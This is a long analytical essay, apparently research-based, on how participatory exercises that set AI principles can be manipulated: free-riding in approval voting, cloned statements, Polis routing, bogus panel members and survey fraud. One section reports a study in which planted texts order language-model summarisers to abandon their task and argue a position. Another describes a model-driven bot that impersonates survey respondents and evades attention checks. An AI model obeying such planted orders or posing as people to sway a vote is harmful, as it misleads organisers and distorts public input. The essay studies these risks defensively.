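PAV isn't unusual in this respect. Peters proved that no rule based on approval ballots can satisfy three modest properties at once when there are at least three places, there are more statements than places, and the number of voters is a multiple of the number of places.

The weak form of proportionality used here applies only when any two voters approve either exactly the same statements or none in common. In that case, if at least n/k of the n voters approve only statement c, then c must get one of the k places. Strategyproofness means that voters can't leave approved statements off their ballot and thereby gain another approved winner while keeping all those they would have had. Weak efficiency means that the rule doesn't choose a statement nobody approves when there are enough approved statements to fill the list.

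The core of the proof uses three voters, four statements and three places. Suppose the first voter approves a and b, the second approves c, and the third approves d. Both c and d must win, and the last place goes to a or b. Suppose it goes to a, and the second voter then approves a as well as c. The slate must still be a, c, d, because otherwise this voter could leave a off the ballot and get both a and c.

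Next, suppose the first voter approves only b. Proportionality now requires b and d to win. The third place must go to c, because if it went to a, the first voter could have gained by leaving a off the ballot while still liking it. Further changes of this kind each force another choice, and the last one contradicts the initial choice of a. A computer search found the argument, but it is short enough to check by hand.

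The condition that the number of voters be a multiple of k matters, because the search found rules with all the properties for some small electorates of other sizes. But the conflict exists whenever there are at least k² voters if proportionality has to protect any group of more than n/(k + 1) voters who approve only one statement, whatever everyone else approves. With ten places, that means every exercise with 100 or more participants. Delemazure, Demeulemeester and colleagues (2022), in *Strategyproofness and Proportionality in Party-Approval Multiwinner Elections*, found a similar conflict when people approve parties that can each win several seats.

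### How much a free-rider needs to know

Free-riding is risky because the statement a voter leaves off might need that one approval to win. Sinay and Gonen (2026) worked out in *Trading Proportionality for Strategic Robustness in Multi-Winner Approval Voting* how many other ballots a voter has to know before free-riding is safe. They call it safe if it can never lose the voter an approved winner, however the remaining people vote, and can sometimes gain one.

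With 100 voters and ten places, a voter who knows ten other ballots can sometimes safely leave off an option they support. If those ten ballots all approve only a, then a is certain of a place without another approval. Knowing eight ballots is never enough, because the unknown votes might leave a one approval short. In general, with n voters and k places, knowing n/k ballots, rounded up, can be enough, while knowing n/(k + 1), rounded down, minus one, never is. Both numbers fall as k grows, so a voter needs to know a smaller share of the ballots when there are more places.

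Sinay and Gonen propose an adjusted rule in which a voter's j-th approved statement is worth d/(j + d − 1) points. Setting d to 1 gives PAV. Setting it to 2 gives weights of 1, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5, ..., so people lose less influence when they already have statements on the slate, and gain less by pretending not to approve those statements. With 100 voters and ten places, knowing 8 ballots is never enough for strategic voting under PAV, and setting d to 2 raises that number to 14. It also doubles the number of people a group needs to guarantee itself a place, from 10 to 20.

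In the earlier contest for the last place, this adjustment would save Y, which would now add 10.9 points, compared with 10 for the free-riding bloc. One more account would reverse the result. The adjustment also makes fake accounts less effective. If the two real camps approve entirely different statements, a bloc would need 17 accounts to be sure of a place, compared with 11 under PAV. This higher threshold would also make a real minority of 12 people lose its place. As d grows, the rule comes closer to top-k approval voting, and the protection for minorities disappears.

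These figures matter less when participants see few ballots, and in an exercise with a recruited panel and private votes, most people will see only their own. The figure of ten is also a best case for the free-rider, because it requires ten people to have approved one statement and nothing else, which would be rare in an exercise where people approve dozens.

But most people would accept some risk. In 2023, anyone could have guessed without seeing a ballot that a statement against endorsing torture would do well, and the results of an earlier exercise would make such guesses easier. *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions* (Lackner, Maly and Nardi, 2023) simulated free-riding in a related setting where voters choose one option on each of several issues. Free-riders gained more often than they lost, but the risk of losing was significant. The paper also found that under many rules it is computationally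 hard to work out whether free-riding will help.

For a lone participant who cares about the whole list, the possible gain is probably too small to be worth the trouble. An organiser with ten members, or one person with ten accounts, has more reason to try, because they know how all ten ballots will be cast and can have the same safe statements left off each one. Quinn and Schneier argue that under E Pluribus Hugo, a bloc that shares no favourites with the other voters can win at most one more place by splitting its votes strategically than by voting honestly. The bloc would also need to know its rivals' totals very accurately.

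### When a model writes the statements

Generative social choice applies the same idea of fair shares when there is no finished list to vote on. Participants describe their views in writing and rate some examples. A language model then drafts a statement meant to satisfy a group of n/k people as well as possible. The procedure adds the statement to the slate, sets aside the n/k people who like it most, and repeats with the rest.

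The method guarantees a version of justified representation, applied to the views that participants report. It therefore assumes that participants answer honestly and that the model accurately judges what they would support. If 25 fake accounts joined the 100 real participants and all described the same view, they would make up a fifth of the total and could claim one statement on a slate of five. The model would draft that statement for them.

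Free-riding is possible here too. Someone who expects a popular statement to win anyway could claim to dislike it. The procedure would then be less likely to set them aside in that round, so they would be more likely to count when it drafted a later statement closer to their other concerns. Written answers make this harder to detect. With approval ballots, organisers can look for accounts that did not approve nine statements almost everyone else approved, but an invented objection in a participant's own words looks much like a sincere one.

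## What can be gained by choosing which statements to submit?

On platforms where people vote on each other's statements, a participant can influence the slate by choosing which statements to submit, just as someone can by inventing an objection. This takes no fake accounts or false votes, because other people do the voting. The simplest method is to submit one idea many times in different words.

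### Copies of one idea

Election researchers call such copies clones. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, defines clones on ranked ballots as options that every voter ranks next to each other. A test that Nicolaus Tideman introduced in 1987, independence of clones, requires that removing all but one of them leaves the result unchanged. (If the winner was one of the removed clones, the remaining one must win.)

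Copying an option can hurt or help the original, depending on the voting rule. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) gives an example with 62 voters who prefer option A and 38 who prefer B. If each person votes for one option and a copy of A splits the 62 evenly, B wins with 38 votes to 31. Under the Borda count, which awards points by rank, a copy of B that everyone ranks just below B also makes B win, by 138 points to 124, because the copy pushes A further down the ballots of B's supporters.

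A few ranking rules pass the test, including instant runoff and the Schulze rule, which compares options in pairs. According to Blair and colleagues, the Schulze rule picks the winner in the Habermas Machine, a system in which a language model drafts group statements for participants to rank. *Habermolt* (2026) applies the same rule to statements written by participants' own AI agents, and somebody there might well try submitting several versions of one statement.

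But two versions are rarely perfect clones, since a few voters will usually rank another option between them. Delemazure proved that with four or more options, none of the three well-known rules in the study keeps the guarantee if even a tiny share of voters does this. In real ballots, including some from small deliberative juries, removing one of a pair was less likely to change the winner when the two were closer to being clones. The guarantee is therefore a useful but not a firm guide.

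Most exercises on AI behaviour use approvals instead of rankings. Copies of a statement don't split its approvals, because people can approve all of them, but they can crowd out other ideas. Suppose all 60 people in the larger camp of the running example approve one statement, and 55 of them approve each of nine others. Ten wordings of the first statement would fill a ten-place list under top-k approval voting. The list would then contain one of the larger camp's ideas instead of ten, and none of the smaller camp's. Group-aware consensus has the same weakness if organisers just take the highest-scoring statements. In 2023, Anthropic's team counted distinct ideas and merged repeated ones, so copies could not take up extra places unless the editors failed to recognise them.

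Choosing the slate by a proportional rule limits what a camp can gain by submitting copies of its statements. If camps of 60 and 40 voters approve entirely different statements, proportional approval voting gives them six and four of the ten places however many copies either submits, so a camp's copies only take places from its own other statements.

This protection fails when the copied statement is one that everybody likes. If all 100 participants approve "The AI should be polite", and someone submits ten wordings of it, each wording adds more to the slate's score than a statement with 60 supporters would, so the ten wordings take all ten places. Every participant approves all ten statements, so the rule's guarantee is met, but the slate covers no question on which people disagree. A company that wanted to avoid awkward commitments could do this without voting.

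Under quadratic voting, submitting the same idea in two wordings can divide its support. In the earlier example, each participant put 5 credits on a statement and it led by 45 votes. If they split those credits evenly between two wordings, each wording leads by only 32 votes and might lose to a rival. If the organisers later merge the wordings and add the votes, the lead becomes 63, because the same credits buy more votes when they are split between two statements. Organisers therefore need to merge duplicate statements before voting starts.

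### Copies that change the bridging scores

Copies of a statement can also affect how Polis groups people. Its map shows the two directions in which votes vary most, and each added statement on a topic increases the variation along that topic's direction.

Suppose a conversation has six statements about safety, four about privacy and two about humour. Each topic splits participants in half, the three splits are unrelated, and everyone votes consistently within a topic. The topics then account for 6, 4 and 2 units of variation, and the map shows the two largest, safety and privacy. Adding three statements about humour would raise its total to 5, so humour would replace privacy on the map. Polis would then no longer check whether people on both sides of the privacy split accept a statement. Real votes are much less tidy, so the switch would be less abrupt.

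The scores that Blair and colleagues propose do not use the map, but they average over the splits created by all the statements, so a split that appears four times counts four times. A statement's score on a split is the lower of its approval rates on the two sides. In one of their examples with six people, persons 1 to 4 approve statement X, and persons 1 and 5 approve statement Y. On the split created by Y, half of Y's two supporters and three quarters of the other four people approve X, so X scores 0.50. On the split created by X, Y scores 0.25. A statement always scores zero on its own split, because nobody on the disapproving side supports it. Averaging over the two splits gives X 0.25 and Y 0.125.

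Suppose someone submits three copies of X, and everyone votes on each copy as they did on X. There are five splits, and X scores zero on four of them.

| | Score of X | Score of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Lower rate, before copying | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Lower rate, after copying X | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Pairwise disagreement, before copying | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Pairwise disagreement, after copying X | 0.07 | 0.09 |

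Y overtakes X under both versions, although no one has changed their mind. Copying a statement can therefore block it. The effect is smaller in a large pool, where adding ten copies to 100 statements would lower the original's score by 9 per cent. Copies also make the earlier attack on these scores easier. In that example, B overtook A under the lower-rate version once statements that only the bloc approved made up more than 22 per cent of the total. If there were 100 other statements, the bloc could pass that share by submitting one such statement and 28 copies of it.

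Blair and colleagues expect contentious issues to attract more statements, which is a reason to give those issues more weight. That seems fair when many people write the statements independently, but it is harder to defend when one person has written 29 of them.

### Who gets to see a statement

A statement also needs to reach voters. Polis shows people one statement at a time and doesn't let them choose the next. The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* explains that the software favours statements that are new, likely to win consensus or good at predicting where people fall on the map, and holds back those that many people pass on. It draws the next statement at random, using these preferences as weights. Gelauff recovered the formula from the source code:

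weight = [(1 − p) × (E + 1) × a × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

Here S is the number of votes so far, and E is the statement's distance from the centre of the map. The smoothed approval rate a is (agrees + 1)/(S + 2), and p is calculated the same way for passes. The last term is the bonus for new statements, which falls from 9 with no votes to 3 after ten votes. The table shows the weights when E is zero.

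| Votes so far | Weight |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1 |
| 10 agree | 6.4 |
| 5 agree, 5 disagree | 1.9 |
| 10 disagree | 0.05 |
| 10 pass | 0.0004 |

A statement with ten agrees is 121 times as likely to come up next as one with ten disagrees. At thirty votes each, Gelauff puts the ratio at 961. A small bloc can therefore keep a statement from being shown often by voting against it early. After ten disagrees, the statement is about one twenty-third as likely to come up next as an ordinary statement that 16 out of 20 people have agreed with. Few real participants will then see it, so the bloc's votes will remain a large part of its total.

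The formula also implies that passing is a more effective way to suppress a statement than disagreeing. Ten passes leave a statement with less than a hundredth of the weight it would have after ten disagrees, unless its position on the map differs greatly between the two cases. Passes lower the consensus score as much as disagrees do, and they look less suspicious. Sincere passes can do the same harm. The Computational Democracy Project mentions a debate about whether people pass on expert opinions because of the technical language.

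The bonus for new statements gives genuine late submissions a chance to be seen, but it also helps anyone who floods the conversation with statements. Suppose a conversation has 128 statements, a typical number, and 16 of 20 voters have approved each. If someone adds 20 new ones, the next person has a 39 per cent chance of seeing one of them first. If every statement were equally likely to be shown, the chance would be 14 per cent. The bonus fades as the new statements collect votes, so an attacker would have to keep adding more.

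This applies only to some Polis conversations. The draw was uniform until Polis introduced the formula in January 2018, and a bug made it uniform again from March 2025 to July 2026. Anthropic's 2023 exercise took place while the formula was in use, so early votes probably affected what its participants saw, unless the team had changed this part of the software too. Gelauff suggests using the bug as a natural experiment on the effects of routing, but there seems to be no published result yet.

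Polis also records people as agreeing with the statements they submit, without asking them. Gelauff used people's other votes to predict their views on 6,980 statements they had written, and predicted disagreement for 18.5 per cent. Some of those predictions will be wrong, and in other cases people may have been putting an opposing view up for discussion. One extra agree vote matters when there are only five votes, but hardly at all when there are 80. The automatic vote also gives a small advantage to someone who submits a clumsy version of an opponent's idea, because the record will list them as a supporter.

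### Moderators and organisers

Moderation is the main defence against copies and floods. Under Polis's strict setting, nobody sees a statement until a moderator approves it. Under the permissive setting, statements appear at once and moderators can remove them later. In Gelauff's main sample, about half of the conversations with a known moderation policy used the strict setting. Strict moderation can stop a flood before it takes up participants' time, but slow approval also means fewer votes for honest authors' statements, since many participants may have left before those statements appear.

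Moderators rejected 45 per cent of the statements participants submitted across the 112 conversations that Gelauff could classify. A few large conversations account for much of this. The median rejection rate was 14 per cent in conversations where participants typically voted on nearly everything available, and 30 per cent in more open-ended ones. Polis doesn't tell participants what happened to their statements.

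Gelauff examined 1,212 statements that moderators rejected after at least ten other people had voted on them. These statements drew 9 percentage points less agreement than others in the same conversations, mostly because more people passed on them, and disagreement did not clearly increase. This fits with moderators removing unclear or irrelevant material rather than unpopular opinions. The data don't cover statements rejected before anyone voted, where a moderator's bias would be hardest to detect.

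Organisers also write statements. The median conversation opened with 23 of these, which made up 18 per cent of the final pool, and organisers can have Polis show them first. Disagreements made up 29 per cent of participants' votes on the opening statements, compared with 17 per cent of their votes on other participants' statements. Organisers may have good reason to choose divisive statements, which help reveal the opinion groups, but their choice also influences which disagreements the groups reflect.

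In 61 per cent of conversations, organisers added statements after voting had begun. Polis doesn't let them edit a participant's statement, so an organiser who wants to fix the wording has to reject it and submit a replacement, which starts with no votes. Gelauff found that about 10 per cent of these later additions closely resembled something a participant had already written, whereas only 0.2 per cent resembled something a participant wrote afterwards. Some of the additions that resembled earlier statements are probably corrected typing errors, but an organiser could use the same method to soften a demand, and the exported data would not link the two versions.

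A closed list makes flooding impossible. In conversations where organisers approved few new statements, the median participant voted on 93 per cent of the statements available, so a bloc would struggle to find a neglected statement on which it could outvote everyone else. But restricting statements also gives the organiser control of almost the whole agenda. If the organiser is the company whose model the principles will govern, participants can't raise an issue that the company would prefer to leave out.

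### Slates from incomplete votes

Most people vote on only a small part of an open list, which makes it hard to tell copies from separate ideas. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three statements and two places on a slate. Half of the participants approve only the first statement, and the other half approve both the second and the third, so all three have 50 per cent approval. A fair slate must include the first, but if nobody votes on more than one of the three, the organisers can't see that the second and third have the same supporters. Picking two at random would leave out the first a third of the time.

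Organisers could try to solve this by planning in advance which combinations of statements to show. But Halpern and colleagues proved that for some list lengths, the number of participants needed to guarantee justified representation grows at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of statements. Doubling the number of statements could require 2,048 times as many people.

Their alternative is software that adjusts the slate as votes come in. It starts with any slate and shows each new participant the statements on it along with some others. It estimates whether swapping in one of the others would raise the slate's score under proportional approval voting, makes the swap if so, and repeats. In tests on 13 Polis datasets, each person voted on 20 statements, and the software built slates of five, seven and ten statements. In 83 per cent of cases, the best version passed a test that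 is enough to establish fair representation. Top-k approval voting fell short in 38 per cent, even though it had everyone's votes on every statement. A live exercise could turn out differently, because the researchers had used a prediction model to fill in missing votes and had removed statements with more than 60 per cent approval.

No one seems to have tested the method against a bloc. Its guarantees depend on participants arriving in random order. If ten accounts arrive first, they can influence which statements later participants see, much as they can in Polis. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed plan avoids this. They also note that late statements may not get enough votes for the guarantee to cover them, and suggest a submission deadline. A deadline would give moderators time to merge copies before most of the voting, but it would also exclude ideas people have during the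 exercise.

### Text written by models, and for them

Language models make it easy to produce a hundred wordings of one idea that share few words, and a moderator could well fail to notice that they repeat the same idea. There seems to be no published test of this on a platform where people vote on statements. The nearest evidence comes from governments. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) collected 84 cases in which officials or reputable outside sources linked a surge in submissions to AI. The cases include consultations on Japan's energy plan, local plans in the United Kingdom and environmental assessments in Germany.

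The cases don't prove that AI caused the surges, and many of the people involved may just have found it easier to express their views. In nearly all the cases, people used a model to write text and submitted it by hand. Schmitz and colleagues distinguish between more submissions and longer or more complex ones. Limiting the number per person helps only with the first. Fees also discourage mass submissions, but they keep out people who can't afford them, so the researchers recommend building digital identity checks into the most exposed services.

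When organisers receive more text than they can read, they may have a model summarise it, and a participant can then write for the model instead of for other people. Gudiño-Rosero (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, using opinions from a British experiment with the Habermas Machine in which groups of about five people answered questions such as whether Scotland should leave the United Kingdom. Gudiño-Rosero replaced one opinion with a manipulative text, such as an order to drop the task and argue for independence. Seven small models then drafted consensus statements with and without the replacement. The analysis covered the 35,521 pairs of drafts in which the one written without the replacement matched the majority's view.

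Groups without a clear majority were the easiest to sway. Planted texts supporting a policy turned 79 per cent of ambiguous drafts and 58 per cent of opposing ones in its favour. Texts opposing a policy worked less well, turning 49 per cent of ambiguous drafts and 35 per cent of favourable ones against it. Direct orders and claims that agreement was impossible worked better than emotional appeals or false statistics. In nearly all the models, attacks favouring the positions of right-wing unionist parties succeeded more often than those favouring left-wing pro-independence parties.

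These rates probably overstate the effect of the manipulative wording in balanced groups. Replacing one opinion out of five can shift the balance of such a group even if the new opinion is sincere, and the rates come from a comparison with the original group rather than with one in which somebody had sincerely changed sides. That explanation works less well for the drafts that went from opposing a policy to supporting it. All the models were small, so the figures may not apply to the strongest current ones.

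Gudiño-Rosero also tested defences on one of the models, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 8B, where attacks changed the draft's position in 57.9 per cent of cases. A detector caught 99 per cent of the planted texts without flagging any real opinions, but removing those texts only lowered the rate to 47.7 per cent. Converting each opinion into a stance and a list of reasons lowered it to 41.6 per cent. The largest drop, to 20.2 per cent, came from training the model to count the stances before writing. Much of the problem was that the model didn't reliably follow the majority even after the attack was removed. The full defence also changed the position of about 15 per cent of drafts when there was no attack. The planted texts came from a fixed set, and an attacker who knew how the detector worked could write something to get past it.

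The test covered only the drafting stage. In the full Habermas Machine procedure, which *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes, people rank several drafts, criticise the winner, rank the revised versions and then choose between the two winners. They could reject a draft that misrepresented them, but if the same planted text had affected every draft, they would have no better one to choose.

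Organisers could also trace each part of a summary back to the submissions behind it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes removing a submission, having the model regenerate the summary and checking what changes. Nobody has yet tested this design in a real exercise. It might well expose a single planted instruction whose removal reverses the conclusion. It would do less against a hundred paraphrases of the same point, because removing one leaves 99. In simulations in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), estimates that treated repeated reports from one source as independent quickly got worse as the reports multiplied. Organisers would have to remove all the similar submissions together to see their combined effect.

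## How easily do fake participants get into online panels and open polls?

Most of the attacks described so far need accounts inside the exercise. When voting is open to whoever has the link, anyone can create them. The 2023 exercise recruited its participants through a survey company, so an outsider couldn't simply add ten accounts. The panel was the main defence against fake accounts, but there is a good deal of evidence that fake participants get into such panels.

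### How a panel is filled

A panel is a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys for small payments. Panel companies usually recruit them through online advertising, email lists and self-enrolment, according to *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026). A client tells the company what kinds of people it wants, often with a quota for each, and the company invites members who seem to fit. Clients frequently add screening questions, and some discard answers that arrive too quickly or repeatedly from one internet address, according to a *Plea Agreement* (U.S. District Court, District of New Hampshire, 2025) in a fraud case discussed below.

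The company that sells a sample may not have recruited the participants itself. Mercer, a methodologist at the Pew Research Center, got the participants for that study from CloudResearch, which had taken them from a marketplace run by another firm, Cint. An organiser who buys a sample this way depends on checks by companies they may never have dealt with.

Panel members can take as many surveys as they qualify for, and each one pays a little. This gives them a reason to rush, to claim whatever characteristics a survey requires, and to open more than one account.

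### Cheating for pay

Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls from Bogus Respondents* (2020) compared more than 60,000 interviews from six sources. Pew estimated that 4 to 7 per cent of respondents in the widely used opt-in sources were "bogus", pollsters' term for people who make no effort to answer truthfully.

Mercer found more bogus respondents in a survey of 11,114 American adults in November 2024. The survey included four trap questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no. These covered four topics: using Fizzypress, an invented social network; receiving money from a government agency that closed in 1920; visiting the International Space Station; and serving on a rare type of icebreaker. Ten per cent claimed to have been to the space station, and 18 per cent answered yes to at least one question. The two Pew studies defined bogus respondents differently,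 so the figures don't establish a trend. CloudResearch would also normally have turned away some of these people, but it let everyone through for this study.

Removing the people who fell for a trap cut the share of the sample who had said yes to at least ten of 15 other yes/no questions from 7 per cent to 1 per cent. Many of those questions were about uncommon things. Keeping only people whose names and addresses matched a national file of registered voters raised the share to 12 per cent. Many honest people had declined to give their details, while some bogus respondents had supplied details that matched a real voter, possibly somebody else.

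Cheating for pay is often described as noise, which is mostly accurate when it is compared with a deliberate attack. Suppose 60 per cent of real people support a statement, and 180 of the 1,000 participants are bogus. If the 180 agree or disagree at random, measured support falls only to 58 per cent. If they all vote against the statement on behalf of an opponent, support falls to 49 per cent, short of a majority.

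Bogus answers can favour one option. In Mercer's survey, people who gave nonsensical written answers favoured Donald Trump over Kamala Harris by 29 points. In an earlier Pew study that asked about the 2020 election, people who said yes to nearly everything favoured Joe Biden by 34 to 51 points. Mercer thinks many bogus respondents name whoever won.

In a vote on principles, bogus respondents' tendency to agree with everything probably matters more. If 84 per cent of the genuine respondents in each of two opinion groups approve a statement, it scores about 0.71 under group-aware consensus and misses the 2023 cut-off of 0.723. If bogus respondents who agree with everything make up 7 per cent of each group, the score rises to 0.725 and the statement passes. They would also raise the scores of other statements, so they would do little damage where organisers pick from the top of a ranking, as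 they did in 2023.

Bogus respondents often claim to be Hispanic or under 30, perhaps because researchers are looking for these groups. The trap questions flagged Hispanic respondents 22 percentage points more often than non-Hispanic white ones. If an organiser scores each ethnic or age group separately to protect minorities, false answers may therefore be most common in the groups where each vote counts most.

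Real participants also use language models. Zulkey (2024) reports that about a third of online survey takers said they had used tools such as ChatGPT to answer questions. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites a crowdsourcing experiment in which up to 24 per cent of participants did so after being asked not to. It also puts "evidently LLM-mediated" answers at up to 45 per cent in the researchers' own work. The later version, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, gives 45 per cent as the share of pilot participants who copied or pasted on a page with an open question, which suggests language model use but does not prove it.

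Someone who uses a model to help with wording is still one participant with one vote. This would affect an exercise on AI behaviour mainly through the statements people submit, because model-written answers tend to resemble one another. Organisers could then receive many near-copies of an idea that nobody had planned to promote.

### When the supplier is the cheat

In April 2025, American prosecutors unsealed an indictment of eight people connected with two survey companies, Op4G and Slice. Three of the eight had pleaded guilty by March 2026. *Eight Defendants Indicted in International Conspiracy to Bill $10 Million*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Hampshire, sets out the allegations.

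Executives at Op4G began inventing survey data in 2014 to raise revenue. They recruited employees, relatives and friends to take the same surveys repeatedly while posing as ordinary panel members. The conspirators then mixed these answers with genuine ones. For a survey of people with psoriasis, one executive sent the others the quotas and noted that they depended on the response, not the respondent. One person could therefore presumably fill several quotas by answering differently each time.

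The usual checks failed because the conspirators knew them and told the ants how to answer screening questions, how long to stay on a survey and how to hide their internet addresses. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Hampshire's *Third Man Pleads Guilty* says the two companies billed more than $10 million for tainted work, and that fabricated data brought in about 90 per cent of their revenue in the later years. Knowing the sellers did not protect victims either. Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a ‘gut punch’ for researchers* (2026) quotes a victim who lived in the same town as one of the men and used to talk about football with another.

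The motive here was money, and nothing in the court papers suggests that anyone wanted a particular survey result. But people who will claim to have psoriasis for a fee could presumably also be paid to vote for a statement about chatbots. Both take the same preparation, so an attacker with a political aim could hire people who already cheat for pay.

### A program that answers like a person

A language model can fake survey responses for much less than it costs to pay people to do it. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that completes surveys without human help. One part reads the web page and enters the answers. It pauses for a plausible reading time, moves the mouse and types letter by letter, making and correcting spelling mistakes. The other part is a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini in the main tests,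 which answers as an invented person with a given age, sex, race, education, income, party and home state. It keeps a record of its earlier answers so that later ones are consistent with them.

Westwood had the program take 20 standard attention checks, posing as 300 different invented people for each. It passed all but 10 of the 6,000 attempts (99.8 per cent). It never claimed to have visited the moon or committed murder, so trap questions like Mercer's probably wouldn't catch it. It also turned down 97.7 per cent of tasks that are easy for a model but hard for most people, such as reciting part of the US Constitution. Completing a typical survey cost about 5 cents and would have paid $1.50.

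Small changes to the instructions made the program partisan. When Westwood told it to favour the Republicans, support for the party's 2028 presidential candidate rose from 38 to 97 per cent, while the fake respondents' stated party affiliation stayed about the same. This tactic could be especially useful against a bridging score, because fake Democrats who approve a Republican statement create the appearance of agreement between the parties, much as synthetic consensus does on Community Notes.

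Westwood also calculated how many such answers would have changed the leader in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. The polls had about 1,600 respondents on average. Between 10 and 52 fake answers would have put the other candidate ahead, and 55 to 97 would have put that candidate ahead by more than the margin of error. The first range is so low because the polls were nearly tied.

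These results concern what the program can do once it has reached a survey. To save time, Westwood mostly gave the questions directly to the model and skipped the part that imitates a person at a keyboard. The program never joined a working panel. Westwood acknowledges that an attacker would have to create accounts and get the panel to select them. Westwood also expects polls that recruit through random telephone numbers or home addresses to be largely immune.

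The main objection from Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, is that passing one survey does not show that a program can survive for months on the better platforms. Those platforms keep a permanent identity for each member, record behaviour over many surveys, check devices and look for groups of accounts that act alike. The objection still seems right, although one of the five is employed by the survey company Prolific, another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's study rejected their reply. Their complaint that Westwood withheld the code is weaker, since Westwood published the analysis code and held back only the scripts that submit answers.

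An attacker may not need to build up an account history, however, because a bought account comes with its record. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, a researcher named Litman describes Facebook posts in which people buy and sell worker accounts for Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks.

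### How many have got in

Estimates of how many programs already answer surveys differ widely. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that Prolific funded and published in April 2026. The study's detector flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but 16 per cent of 400 from MTurk. The detector had made no mistakes on 249 test surveys, about half of them completed by chatbots. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and hadn't let outsiders examine the detector.

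Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) published their methods in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 tests on 211 people who took the survey in person and on several AI agents, then kept the five tests that agents often failed and people rarely did. The best test checked typing, for instance whether the rhythm was too even or the text had appeared with too few keystrokes. Another hid an instruction in transparent text that only a program would read. The table gives the share of respondents who failed at least one of the five.

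| Source | Respondents | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

Prolific's rate was not significantly different from that of people tested in person. The samples are small, and some of the failures will be real people who pasted an answer or looked something up, so the number of failures is not a count of AI agents. These limitations may also explain part of the gap between the two studies. Both studies found a large difference between MTurk and every other group, which suggests that the choice of supplier matters a lot.

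Zhang and colleagues also asked outside experts to build agents that could beat the tests. The six agents whose designers knew nothing about the survey all failed. One designer, who knew every test and could practise on the survey, built an agent that the tests never caught, although it did not attempt the test for automated browsers. The agent took 22.5 minutes, while a person takes about 8, and cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1.

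Zhang and colleagues find this reassuring because nobody could earn money that way. It is much less reassuring if an attacker wants a particular result. A hundred completed surveys would cost $623, a small sum for a company or campaign that cares how a widely used chatbot behaves. The accounts would cost extra. Keeping the tests secret seems to be better protection than the running cost, and Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to keep changing the tests.

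Fake answers could also distort measures of opinion about AI in particular. At the end of the survey, participants rated how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys. Those who had failed a test gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for the rest. This raised the MTurk average well above that of the people tested in person, and the difference was no longer significant once the researchers removed the suspect responses. An exercise that asks what AI should be allowed to do could pick up the same bias even if nobody intended it.

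Most of these tests need adapting for a vote on statements. The typing test doesn't work on someone who only clicks "Agree" and "Disagree", so organisers would have to add a written question. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) suggests another approach, as its main finding is that AI use can be detected from patterns across a respondent's whole set of answers. Its benchmark covers answers that a model has polished, written in full or produced while acting as an invented person. Nobody seems to have tried this approach on Polis votes, where many people respond to only a small part of the list.

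### Fake members in a panel of 1,000

Suppose an organiser buys a panel of 1,000 people, fake members replace randomly chosen real ones, and everyone votes on a statement. The number of fake members needed to shift the result by five percentage points depends on how much support the statement has among real members.

| Real support | Fakes needed to raise it by five points | Fakes needed to lower it by five points |
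|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 60% | 125 | 84 |
| 80% | 250 | 63 |

In a panel of 1,000, a bloc of 10 per cent is 100 fake participants, and if they all vote the same way on an evenly divided question, they move the result by five points. If the fakes were added to 1,000 real participants instead of replacing some of them, it would take 112 to make up 10 per cent of the panel or to move the result by five points. Far fewer can change the outcome of a close question. If 52 per cent of real participants support a statement, 39 fakes among the 1,000 can take away its majority by voting against it.

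Getting 100 fakes into the sample is the harder part. Prolific has about 200,000 active users, according to Zulkey. If a panel of that size invited members at random, an attacker would need some 22,000 accounts to expect 100 of the 1,000 places. Screening questions lower this number if the attacker knows which answers qualify. If only one in five real members qualifies and every fake does, about 4,400 accounts are enough. A panel that gives places to whoever responds first would be easier still to infiltrate, since a program can watch for new surveys all day. A dishonest supplier could fill the 100 places itself.

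The table also assumes that everyone votes on every statement, but in 2023 the average statement received only 34 votes. If 900 participants were real and 100 were fake, the real ones would have cast around 31 of those votes. Without a cap on votes per person, 100 fakes that kept voting until that statement came up would have outnumbered the real voters on it three to one.

### Floods through an open link

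An attacker doesn't need an invitation to take part in an open poll or consultation. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. It received more than 22 million comments. The office of New York's Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press.

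The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* reports that about 8.5 million of the comments came from a campaign that the largest broadband companies paid for, and about 7.7 million apparently came from one college student in California.

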